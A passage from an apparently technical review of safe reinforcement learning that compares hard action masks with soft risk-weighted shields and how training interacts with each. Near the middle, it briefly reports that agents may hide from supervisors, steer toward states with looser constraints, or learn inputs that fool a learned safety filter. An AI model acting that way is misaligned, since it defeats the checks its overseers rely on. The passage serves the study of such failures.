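|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Accelerate | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
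| Brake | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Turn left | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Turn right | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Expected risk** | | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| **KL divergence from base** | | 0 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

Neither kind of constraint is safer in general. The veto above 0.5 gives a lower expected risk than the probabilistic shield but a higher one than exponential weights with $\lambda = 5$. Most of the veto's remaining risk comes from the right turn. The veto allows this action because its risk is exactly 0.5, and doubles its probability by removing accelerating. The shield leaves the right turn's probability almost unchanged because the turn's risk is close to the base policy's average of 0.48.

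Every constraint in the table makes turning left more likely, even though it has a one in five chance of causing a crash. Turning left is safer than what the car would otherwise have done, but braking is safer still. Exponential weights make turning left less likely only when $\lambda$ is large enough. With $\lambda = 10$, the probability of turning left falls to 0.06 and the expected risk to about 0.02.

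A fairer comparison fixes the expected risk. Vetoing actions with a risk above 0.5 gives an expected risk of 0.24, which exponential weights match when $\lambda$ is about 2.6. Their KL divergence is then 0.32, less than half of the veto's 0.69. But the reweighted car still accelerates about 19% of the time, with a 72% chance of crashing when it does, while under the veto it never takes an action with a risk above 0.5. Exponential weights give the policy closest to the base policy for a given limit on average risk, and the veto gives the closest one that never takes the banned actions. The smaller divergence is no advantage if the designer cares about the worst action the car might take.

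The probabilistic shield has a KL divergence of 0.144, close to the minimum of 0.141 that exponential weights achieve at the same expected risk. For this car, the exact shape of the curve therefore matters much less than its steepness.

### Weights that depend on a budget

All the weight functions so far, apart from the veto, also penalize small risks. A designer may prefer to leave the policy alone while it is within its limits. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that have a fixed cost budget for each episode. Before deployment, they train four networks to predict the total cost still to come after each action, and they use the highest of the four predictions to guard against underestimates. If $C(a)$ is that prediction and $B$ is the budget that remains, the weight is

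$$w(a) = e^{-[C(a) - B]_+} \qquad \text{with } [x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$$

An action keeps its full weight if its predicted cost is within the remaining budget. Otherwise, its weight falls exponentially with the predicted excess. With 3 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 2 has a weight of 1, and one with a predicted cost of 5 has a weight of 0.14. If the agent then uses 2 units and the predictions stay the same, the weights fall to 0.37 and 0.02. The agent becomes more cautious as the budget runs out, without any change to the networks.

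These weights use predicted cost in place of the probability of harm. The two are equal if harm costs one unit and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. The formula has no separate $\lambda$, so the scale of the costs sets the strength of the downweighting. Halving the unit of cost, for example, doubles every excess and so squares every weight.

This weighting is also closer to a veto than plain exponential weights are. If the excess is multiplied by a constant that grows without bound, the weight becomes a step at the remaining budget. Actions within the budget then keep their original relative probabilities, and if there are none, only the action with the lowest predicted cost remains. Kwon and colleagues define almost the same rule, with the same fallback, as a hard variant of their shield, but they prefer the graded version because it is less sensitive to small prediction errors.

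In practice, the shield is somewhat more lenient than the formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing it with the predicted cost. For continuous actions, the shield draws eight candidates from the base policy and reweights only those. If all eight are dangerous, it must still pick one of them, even if a safe action exists.

*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) derives a weight function that begins to fall more gently. The weight stays at one up to a threshold $\tau$ and then falls with the square of the excess, as in $e^{-k[C(a) - \tau]_+^2}$, where $k$ sets the steepness. With $k = 1$, an action 0.5 units above the threshold keeps a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.61 for a plain exponential of the excess. At 2 units above, the weights are 0.02 and 0.14 respectively. Small errors near the threshold therefore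 reduce the weight less, and large excesses reduce it more. Training also adjusts the threshold, lowering it after the policy has exceeded its budget so that the penalty covers more actions.

### Reward penalties and random exceptions

Subtracting $\lambda r(a)$ from a logit is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the reward in one case. Some training methods reward a policy for randomness as well as for scoring well. In a single decision with known values, the best policy under such a method gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a constant, the temperature, so a penalty on the value becomes a multiplicative factor on the probability. Li and colleagues derive their weight function this way, from a cost term in the training objective.

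Without that bonus for randomness, a penalty tends to act as a switch. Suppose one manoeuvre earns 10 points with a 20% risk of a crash and another earns 9 points with no risk. An agent that picks the higher expected score always takes the risky one if the penalty for a crash is 4 points, and never if it is 6. Reweighting makes the risky manoeuvre rarer by degrees. However, a reward penalty can teach the agent to avoid situations that leave it with only bad options, which reweighting a fixed policy by one-step risk cannot do.

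Yang and colleagues reweight the policy during training and also add a penalty of $-\ln P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, about 0.39 for the car, to the training objective. They add it because a graded shield still allows some unsafe actions, and an agent may learn to favour those that earn high rewards. They state that this penalty is not itself a shield.

A veto with random exceptions can also resemble soft downweighting. Yang and colleagues include one among their comparisons, a rejection-based shield that accepts any action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. It never rules an action out completely, but the exceptions don't depend on how risky the action is. Suppose the car follows a veto on risks above 0.3 nine times out of ten and its base policy the rest of the time. It accelerates with probability 0.05 and turns right with probability 0.02, so it takes the riskier of the two forbidden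 actions more often, just as the base policy does. With exponential weights at $\lambda = 5$, it also accelerates with probability 0.05, but turns right with probability 0.06. The expected risks are similar, at 0.11 with random exceptions and 0.10 with exponential weights. With random exceptions, the veto's weight function is still a step, but it drops to a small positive number instead of zero, so it treats a risk of 0.31 the same as a risk of 0.99.

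## What the policy learns under each constraint

The calculations so far took the base policy as given. A constraint applied during training also affects the base policy the agent learns, because it determines which actions the agent tries and how each result changes the network. This matters if someone later removes or changes the constraint. It also matters for soft downweighting, because training can counteract a weight that is small but not zero.

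### The gradient under a mask

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make each action the agent takes more or less likely according to the return that followed. For a softmax policy that drew action $a_j$ and received return $G$, the push on the logit of action $a_i$ is

$$G\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi(a_i \mid s)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is one for the drawn action and zero for the others.

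Huang and Ontañón calculate this for an example with four equally likely actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table shows the push on each logit after the agent draws the first action. It covers no constraint and a mask on the third action, and adds soft downweighting for comparison, which multiplies the third action's probability by 0.1 before rescaling.

| Action | No constraint | Weight of 0.1 on the third | Mask on the third |
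|---|---|---|---|
| First (drawn) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Second | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| Third | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Fourth | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the third logit with a large negative constant, so changing that logit has no effect on the policy and its gradient is zero. Huang and Ontañón use the same observation to prove that training with a mask is sound. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires, so the updates follow the gradient of the masked policy's expected return.

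On average, the policy gradient for an action's logit equals the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average. Soft downweighting uses the reweighted probability in this product, so the agent still learns about a risky action, but more slowly. A mask sets a forbidden action's probability to zero, so the agent learns nothing about that action in that state.

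### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with reward penalties in their strategy game, on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. Each command has eight parts, including the square of the unit to act. Usually only two squares hold a suitable unit, so a random choice is right one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. The mask covered this part and the choice of attack target, so agents could still get other parts wrong. The table gives the average return over four training runs.

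| Map | Mask | Penalties (four sizes, from 0 to 1) | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 0 to 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0 to 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 0.25 to 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.4 |

With a mask, the agents found their first reward within about 400 of the 500,000 training steps on every map. With penalties, they needed between 8,000 and 17,000 steps on the 10×10 map. Without a mask or penalty on that map, about 193 of an agent's 200 commands per game were invalid. Penalties of 0.01 or more taught agents to make almost no invalid commands by the end of training, but these agents also gathered almost no resources.

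The last column shows the results for agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with the mask and then tested without it. On the 16×16 map, such an agent selected an invalid unit about 165 times per game, out of at most 200 commands, because it had never received a gradient that discouraged this. It still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, because it chose good actions when it did select a valid unit.

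### Why unmasked training suppresses useful actions

Masked and unmasked updates are both valid, so validity doesn't explain this gap. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its logit there. But the network uses the same parameters for every state and represents the staircase much like the corridor, so the logit for descending also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

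To make this precise, they assume that each logit is the product of a vector of state features $\phi(s)$ and a vector of parameters for the action. Let $a$ be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in a new state $s^*$. The result needs two conditions. In visited states, $a$ must always be worse than the best valid action, and the features of $s^*$ must overlap with a weighted average of the visited states' features. Training step $\tau$ then lowers the logit of $a$ in $s^*$ by

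$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_\tau$ is the advantage and the average runs over visited states. If all $n$ actions start out equally likely and $K_T$ is the sum of these drops over $T$ steps, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

The softmax's numerator for $a$ is now $e^{-K_T}$ times its starting value. The updates to all the logits in a state sum to zero, so the other logits have risen by $K_T$ in total. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax's denominator can't have fallen below its starting value. The probability of $a$ is therefore at most $e^{-K_T}$ times what it was at the start.

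The bound is exponential in $K_T$, which need not grow in proportion to the number of training steps. Each drop contains the factor $\pi_\tau(a \mid s)$, so the drops get smaller as the action becomes rarer in visited states. Still, with 43 actions, a modest $K_T$ of 5.4 reduces the action's probability from 0.023 to about 0.0001.

A bonus for randomness in the training objective keeps an action's probability above $e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the size of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This lower limit gives little protection at ordinary settings. Huang and Ontañón used $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the limit is $e^{-10{,}000}$ when the largest reward is 1.

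Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which the agent can descend only from a ladder, after killing eight monsters. In unmasked training, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Masked agents kept it between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the lack of a mask mostly slowed learning.

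The same thing could happen to an action that matters for safety. If a car loses points whenever it swerves onto the verge of a clear road, training may also make swerving less likely in the rare situation where it would prevent a crash. A mask that forbids swerving on clear roads avoids this because it leaves the logit unchanged. Soft downweighting only reduces the effect. In the four-action example, a weight of 0.1 cut the push on the third logit from 0.25 to 0.03.

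### Preparing an agent to work without a mask

Computing a mask requires knowing which actions are valid, which may be easy in a simulator but difficult or impossible on a real robot. A masked agent gets no practice at identifying valid actions itself. Zabounidis and colleagues found that after masked training, the network's features for states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with its features for states where the action was invalid, so the network barely distinguished them.

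Their remedy keeps the mask during training but adds a small output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid in the current state. The prediction errors also train the features that the policy uses. Training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy a lot, such as ruling out an action it would probably have taken. At deployment, the agent builds a mask from its own predictions.

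This brought the correlation down to about 0.4, and the predictions were 99% accurate. In Craftax, the agent scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted masks, which was close to the 43.9 scored by the agent that had never used a mask. When training weighted errors without regard to their effect on the policy, the score with predicted masks was only 21.2. Evidently, a few mistakes about rare but essential actions can greatly harm performance even when overall accuracy is high.

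An agent trained with masks but without the extra task of predicting validity fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when its own predictions replaced the true masks. The fall was much steeper than in Huang and Ontañón's game, but the two tests differ. Without training in predicting validity, this agent may well have produced masks that blocked the right actions, which is worse than having no mask.

An agent's dependence on a safety constraint is a problem only if the constraint may be removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that agents can come to rely on a safety filter and perform poorly without it, but that this does no harm if the filter stays on. Removing a mask against dangerous actions would risk more than a poor score. The agent could take those actions, because the network's logits for them result only from training in other states.

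### When the update ignores the shield

Huang and Ontañón's proof assumes that the update uses the masked policy. In many shielded agents, the shield instead rejects unsafe actions until the policy proposes a safe one, and the learning algorithm then updates the base policy as if the shield had not intervened. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even when the shield has perfect information about safety.

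The four-action example shows what goes wrong. With the third action forbidden, the agent draws each of the others a third of the time, while the update assumes probabilities of a quarter. Averaged over draws, the push on each logit is the reward times the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_A}\big[\nabla_l \ln \pi(a)\big] = \pi_A - \pi = (0.083,\ 0.083,\ -0.25,\ 0.083)$$

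All the actions earn the same reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. But the mismatched update lowers the forbidden action's logit, and it would raise that logit if every reward were −1. Many algorithms subtract the average return from each reward, which removes this drift on average, though individual updates still change the forbidden logit.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a condition for learning from another policy's behaviour: the acting policy must sometimes take every action that the updated policy might take. A hard veto breaks this condition by design. Soft downweighting satisfies it as long as the weights stay above zero, but the update must still account for the weights. Yang and colleagues do this by differentiating through the shield, and they prove that their method converges to an optimal policy with perfect safety information.

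In practice, the mismatch does not always reduce reward. Huang and Ontañón tested agents that acted with the mask but updated without it. These agents scored 40 on the two mid-sized maps, 38.5 on the largest and 59.6 on the smallest, where they learned to cross the map for extra resources. But their policy changed far more between updates than it did with correct masking, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for correctly masked agents. Huang and Ontañón expect this instability to hurt performance in harder tasks.

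### The shield as part of the environment

Another way to remove the mismatch is to treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the shield replaces it if it is forbidden, and the algorithm credits the result to the proposed action. From the agent's perspective, a forbidden action then has the same effect as some safe action. *Safety Filtering While Training* specifies that algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour must record the proposed action for this purpose, not the corrected one.

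*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield used in this way need not reduce long-run performance. The proof requires that training start inside the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, and that the filter change an action if and only if the action could take the agent out of that set. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind then also converges in the filtered one, and the policy it finds, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that is certain to stay safe. The policy may keep proposing dangerous actions, which is harmless as long as the filter remains in place. In tests on simulated robots, filtered agents had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

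This theorem counters the common objection that hard constraints necessarily hold learning back, but it applies only to the end of training. It doesn't establish how long learning takes or whether a given deep network will reach the optimum. Projection onto the nearest safe action can make the optimum harder to reach, because many unsafe proposals turn into the same safe action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

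Suppose a car may steer at an angle of at most 0.2, the best angle is 0.1, and the policy proposes 0.5. The filter changes this to 0.2. Proposals of 0.4 or 0.6 would have had the same result, so the rewards don't indicate that a smaller angle would be better. Many algorithms learn a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and improve the policy by following the critic's slope. An accurate critic is flat everywhere above 0.2, so a policy without randomness would keep proposing 0.5, and the car would keep steering at 0.2.

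The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. The critic then evaluates only the actions the car executes, and it correctly assigns a higher value to 0.1 than to 0.2. But slightly changing a proposed angle of 0.5 doesn't change the executed angle, so the derivative of the filter is zero and the policy still doesn't change. With several action dimensions, the filter removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the allowed set.

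Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs, and that for one group of algorithms with random policies, even the individual updates are identical. The designs behave differently for deterministic policies. In three of four simulated tasks, including balancing a quadrotor and managing a building's energy use, the agent did better when the filter was treated as part of the environment. They argue this is because a learned critic is never perfectly accurate and so is seldom completely flat, whereas the filter's derivative is always zero in the direction that matters.

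A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 0.5 is then penalized more than one of 0.4, which moves the policy back towards 0.2. Below 0.2, the ordinary reward guides learning. With remedies of this type, filters inside the policy did at least as well as filters in the environment but took 3 to 12 times as much computation. In a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles, however, the penalty slightly reduced the return of agents with random policies.

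Masks avoid aliasing, in which different proposals become the same action. Under an exact mask, the policy never samples a forbidden action. The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues shrinks the whole range of actions into the allowed set, so different proposals remain different actions.

### How training can undo a soft weight

A projected action loses information, but the agent can't get past the projection. With soft downweighting it can. Take a state with one risky and one safe action, and give the risky one a weight of 0.1. If the base policy chooses it with probability $p$, the reweighted policy chooses it with probability

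$$q = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + (1 - p)}$$

A base probability of 0.5 gives $q = 0.09$. But 0.91 gives $q = 0.5$, so the agent again takes the risky action half the time, and 0.989 gives $q = 0.9$. A weight of 0.1 subtracts 2.3 from the risky action's logit, so the network only has to learn to add 2.3. It can also offset a weight of 0.001, which subtracts 6.9, but no finite logit can offset a weight of zero.

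If training maximises the reward of the reweighted policy and the risky action earns more than the safe one, the network will learn to offset the weight. The gradient on the risky action's logit is $q$ times the action's advantage, where $q$ is its probability after reweighting. This gradient is small at first because $q$ is small, but it is positive and grows with $q$. The weight therefore delays the risky behaviour without preventing it. Plain reward maximisation also tends towards policies that almost always choose the same action, which a finite weight affects least. If the base policy takes the risky action with certainty, the weight cancels in the rescaling and has no effect.

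A policy adapts to a constraint only if it is still being trained, and whether it adapts then depends on the learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones their policy selects, as with a mask, a shield or a human who intervenes. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and keep those that get the most reward, find the policy with the highest reward given the modification, so they would offset a soft weight. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will take the best action at every later step, does not account for the modification and finds the policy that would be best without it.

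An agent that learns as if there were no veto may head for a shortcut whose last step the veto forbids. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates with the next action instead of the best one, so whether it accounts for the veto depends on which next action the designer supplies. It does if the update uses the action the agent carried out, but not if it uses the action the policy selected.

Algorithms that take a constraint into account can also work around a hard veto. They cannot restore the probability of a vetoed action, but the veto covers only the actions that the risk estimate catches. Langlois and Everitt write that the agent may steer towards states where the constraint is looser, for example by hiding from its supervisor, or choose actions that don't trigger the constraint. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a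 learned filter.

The safety loss of Yang and colleagues counters the incentive to undo a soft weight. Its effect is easy to calculate for a single decision. Suppose the risky action causes harm with probability 0.9, so that the probabilistic shield gives it a weight of 0.1, and that it still earns one point more on average than the harmless alternative. With a coefficient $\alpha$ on the safety loss, training maximises

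$$q + \alpha \ln(1 - 0.9\,q)$$

which is greatest at $q = 1.11 - \alpha$ for any $\alpha$ between 0.11 and 1.11. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the fully trained agent takes the risky action 61% of the time, and with $\alpha = 1$ it does so 11% of the time. Below 0.11 it always takes it, and above 1.11 it never does. The shield's weight doesn't appear in the result. It protects the agent early in training, but after that the size of the loss decides how much risk remains.

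In Yang and colleagues' experiments, values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. With noisy sensors, agents trained with both the shield and the loss committed about 16% fewer violations than agents with the shield alone, and about 26% fewer than agents with the loss alone. The loss mattered more than the shield in a car-racing task, where the sensors didn't capture the car's momentum, but less in two grid games.

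### What the agent never finds out about forbidden actions

A constraint also limits the evidence that the agent collects. Under a veto, the car never learns that an apparent obstacle was only a plastic bag. With exponential weights at $\lambda = 5$, the car accelerates in about 5% of such cases, which tests the estimate. If the estimate is right, 72% of those tests end in a crash.

The safety loss lets the agent learn to avoid an action without trying it, because Yang and colleagues calculate the safety of every available action from their logical rules. But what the agent learns this way is only as accurate as the rules and the sensor readings, and it can't discover from the loss that they are mistaken.

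*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) studies shields that improve as data arrive. The designer knows which transitions between states are possible but not their probabilities. While the agent trains, the system counts the transitions it observes, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Suppose the risk of an action lies somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

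The cautious shield can keep blocking an action because its range is wide, even though the range narrows only if the agent tries the action. Brorholt and colleagues note that the shield doesn't distinguish between an action known to be risky and one that hasn't been explored enough. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose uniformly among all actions. In two of their five test environments, agents without this exception failed to find routes with higher rewards. In some of the others, the exception made no significant difference because the first permitted route was already good.

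Like the random exceptions that Yang and colleagues tested, these steps don't depend on how dangerous an action appears. Graded weights could allow the same amount of exploration but steer it away from the worst actions. But if the weights depended on a cautious estimate, they would also steer exploration away from actions that look bad only because there is little data on them. A designer would therefore need to separate estimated risk from uncertainty about that risk. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring states and actions that the agent has seldom visited.

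Caution most clearly reduced return in an environment where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. The table shows the final policy's average return and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Shield | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| From the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive and cautious | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the one that used the true probabilities, but it reduced the agent's remaining return by more than half. Much of that difference comes from not knowing the probabilities, since both shields used the same risk limit.

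A more cautious shield didn't always make the policy safer. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe under the cautious shield, compared with 7.3% with no shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent settles early on an imperfect route. Because it has flown that route often, the estimated range for its risk is narrow, and the route looks safer than alternatives the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if one of the alternatives is better.

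Each new shield also changes the environment in which the agent learns. In three of the five environments, the return dropped after the first update and recovered as the policy adjusted. More frequent updates made the gravity agent safer but lowered its return. With an update every 250 episodes, it had no unsafe episodes and a return of −2.3, compared with 8.2% unsafe episodes and a return of 12.9 with an update every 2,000. In another environment, where an ant has to get past a predator, frequent updates worsened both safety and return, with 9.7% unsafe episodes and a return of −10.7, compared with 4.0% and 6.1 with infrequent updates. Brorholt and colleagues found no interval that worked best in every environment. They propose starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it during training.

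## Experiments that compare the two on safety and reward

Yang and colleagues ran an early direct comparison of soft downweighting with a hard veto, and the soft method did better on both safety and reward. But the agents also learned differently under the two methods, and the published scores suggest that this difference explains much of the gap.

### A soft shield against a rejecting one

The comparison used three simulated environments, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15×15 grid and must avoid stationary fires. In Pac-Man, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track and must keep off the grass. Running into a fire ends the episode, while driving on the grass carries no penalty.

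Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 600,000 steps each, with five random seeds. One had no shield, one had a hard shield that rejected unsafe actions, one had the same hard shield with random exceptions, and one had the probabilistic shield and the safety loss. All the shielded agents had the same sensors and safety rules.

Some runs used perfect sensors. In others, neural networks estimated the probability of nearby danger with over 99% accuracy. The soft shield used these probabilities directly, but the rejecting shield takes only yes-or-no inputs, so the experimenters rounded them. For example, if the estimated probability of fire is 0.6 above the agent and 0.4 to its right, the rejecting shield forbids moving up and treats moving right as safe.

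The paper puts violations and returns on a scale from 0 to 1. With noisy sensors, the soft method's violations were 0.245 lower than the rejecting shield's, and its return was 0.065 higher. With perfect sensors, its violations were 0.257 lower and its return was 0.048 higher. In relative terms, the soft method cut violations by about 41% in both cases.

The table shows the published scores averaged over all six versions of the environments. The last two rows come from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time.

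| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Return, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield (uses no safety sensors) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Rejecting shield with exceptions | – | – | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Soft shield and safety loss | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Soft shield only | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
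| Safety loss only | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The comparison slightly favours the soft method because the size of its safety loss can be tuned, while the plain rejecting shield has no such setting. For each version of each environment, Yang and colleagues tried several sizes of safety loss and reported the one with the fewest violations.

### How much of the gap comes from training

With perfect sensors, the soft shield forbids the same actions as the rejecting shield. Every sensor reads zero or one, and the safety rules in these environments add no uncertainty of their own, so every action gets a weight of zero or one. Graded weights therefore can't explain any of the gap between the two shields' results.

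The updates do differ. The rejecting shield changes the agent's actions but not the policy that the algorithm updates, which is the mismatch described earlier. Yang and colleagues did not include a mask with a correct update among their baselines, but with perfect sensors the "soft shield only" agent is effectively one. That agent had a higher return than the rejecting shield in all six versions and fewer violations in five. In the sixth, both had almost no violations. Correcting the update therefore seems to improve a hard veto considerably.

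Adding the safety loss to the exact mask lowered violations from 0.44 to 0.34, mostly in Car Racing. It should have had no effect. An exact mask guarantees that the chosen action is safe according to the rules, so the loss is zero. Some of the drop may be chance, increased by picking the best loss size for each version, or the code may differ from the formula.

Graded weights can matter only with noisy sensors, but the gap between the two methods was about the same there as with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the sensor readings harms safety. Their averages provide little evidence for this, since the rejecting shield had slightly fewer violations with noisy sensors than with perfect ones. At 99% accuracy, few readings are likely to be uncertain enough for rounding to matter, so less reliable sensors would have been a better test.

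Without an added safety loss, soft downweighting was sometimes less safe than rejection. In the easier version of Stars with noisy sensors, the rejecting shield had almost no violations, while the soft shield had a violation score of 0.29 and the highest return of any agent, 0.95. This would be expected if the policy learned to offset the small weights on risky but profitable actions. Adding a safety loss with a coefficient of only 0.1 reduced violations to 0.01 and the return to 0.68.

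Raising the safety loss coefficient from 1 to 5 increased violations and lowered returns in all six versions.

### Why the veto did badly in Car Racing

In Car Racing, the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The violation scores were 0.76 with the shield and 0.58 without it, a difference of 18 percentage points.

The shield's rules leave out the car's momentum. For example, if there is grass only on the left, they forbid turning left and accelerating, whatever the speed. A fast car can therefore slide onto the grass while taking only permitted actions. Yang and colleagues argue that when sensors are insufficient in this way, an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn, which the rejecting shield never allows.

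That can't be the whole explanation, because with perfect sensors the correctly updated mask forbids the same actions, yet its violations averaged 0.45, well below the score with no shield. The faulty update probably caused much of the harm.

Chance may also explain some of the difference. On the track with sharper curves, Yang and colleagues varied how often the rejecting shield let any action through. Violations were 0.57 at 10%, 0.95 at 20% and 0.45 at 50%. A real effect of the exceptions would be unlikely to vary so irregularly, so differences of 18 points between averages of five runs need some caution.

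### Three hard constraints with different rewards

Even among hard constraints, reward varies with how the system handles a forbidden action and what the learning algorithm records. Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small quadrotor steady under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All three methods relied on the same set of provably safe states, so none had a better safety check.

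None of the constrained agents broke a safety rule, while the unconstrained agents did so even after they had finished learning. The difference from Car Racing is that the model here includes speed and the largest possible disturbance.

On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Krasowski and colleagues suspect that projection does worse because it keeps moving the agent to the edge of the allowed set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. The masking result is harder to interpret because the average combines exact masks for discrete actions with the cruder rescaling for continuous ones.

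Training details also made a clear difference. Replacement and projection both worked best with a small penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the constraint intervened, and both then earned more reward than the average unconstrained agent. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but hurt replacement, most noticeably with an algorithm that assumes its data come from its current policy.

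These experiments didn't test a soft method, so they can't show whether soft downweighting would have led to higher reward. They do show that a hard veto doesn't have to reduce reward, at least on two fairly simple control tasks with an accurate model.

### Changing only the hardness

A cleaner test keeps the trained agent fixed and changes only the rule for choosing actions. Kwon and colleagues did this with two variants of their budget-based shield. The soft variant lowers the weights of actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and the hard variant removes those actions.

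The agents adapt to a new task using a record of their own earlier episodes, without any change to the network, so training cannot offset the weights during the test. In three of the five environments, an agent must find a goal but cannot see it or the obstacles. One of these is a grid, and the other two use a simulated point robot and a simulated car. In the remaining two environments, a simulated ant and a two-legged "half-cheetah" run at speeds that the agents did not train on.

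The soft and hard shields gave similar returns and costs in most environments. In several, the hard shield had a slightly lower cost, sometimes with a small loss of return, as on the grid. The main exception was the half-cheetah, where the hard shield earned a higher return than the soft one but was less safe, incurring a higher cost.

Kwon and colleagues also counted how often the soft shield chose an action that failed the budget check, and how often none of the eight sampled actions passed it. These counts help explain both results. The table covers decisions made before the agent exceeded its budget.

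| Environment | Soft shield chose a failing action | No sampled action passed |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car robot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Half-cheetah | 22.5% | 20.7% |

The two columns are nearly equal, so when at least one action passed, the soft shield almost always chose a passing one, as the hard shield must. Both shields also keep the passing actions in their original proportions. They therefore differed mainly when no action passed, which was rare except for the half-cheetah.

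For the half-cheetah, the fallback determined about a fifth of all actions. In those cases, the hard shield picked the action with the lowest predicted cost, while the soft shield spread its choice over all eight actions. Picking the lowest predicted cost works well only if the predictions are accurate. The error in predicting what would happen next was largest for the half-cheetah, at about five times that of the car robot, which had the second largest. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the hard shield's threshold and fallback can amplify such errors.

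Even with sixteen sampled actions instead of eight, about 20% of the half-cheetah's decisions still had no passing action. In the two running tasks, sampling more actions raised both return and cost, and did so more consistently under the hard shield.

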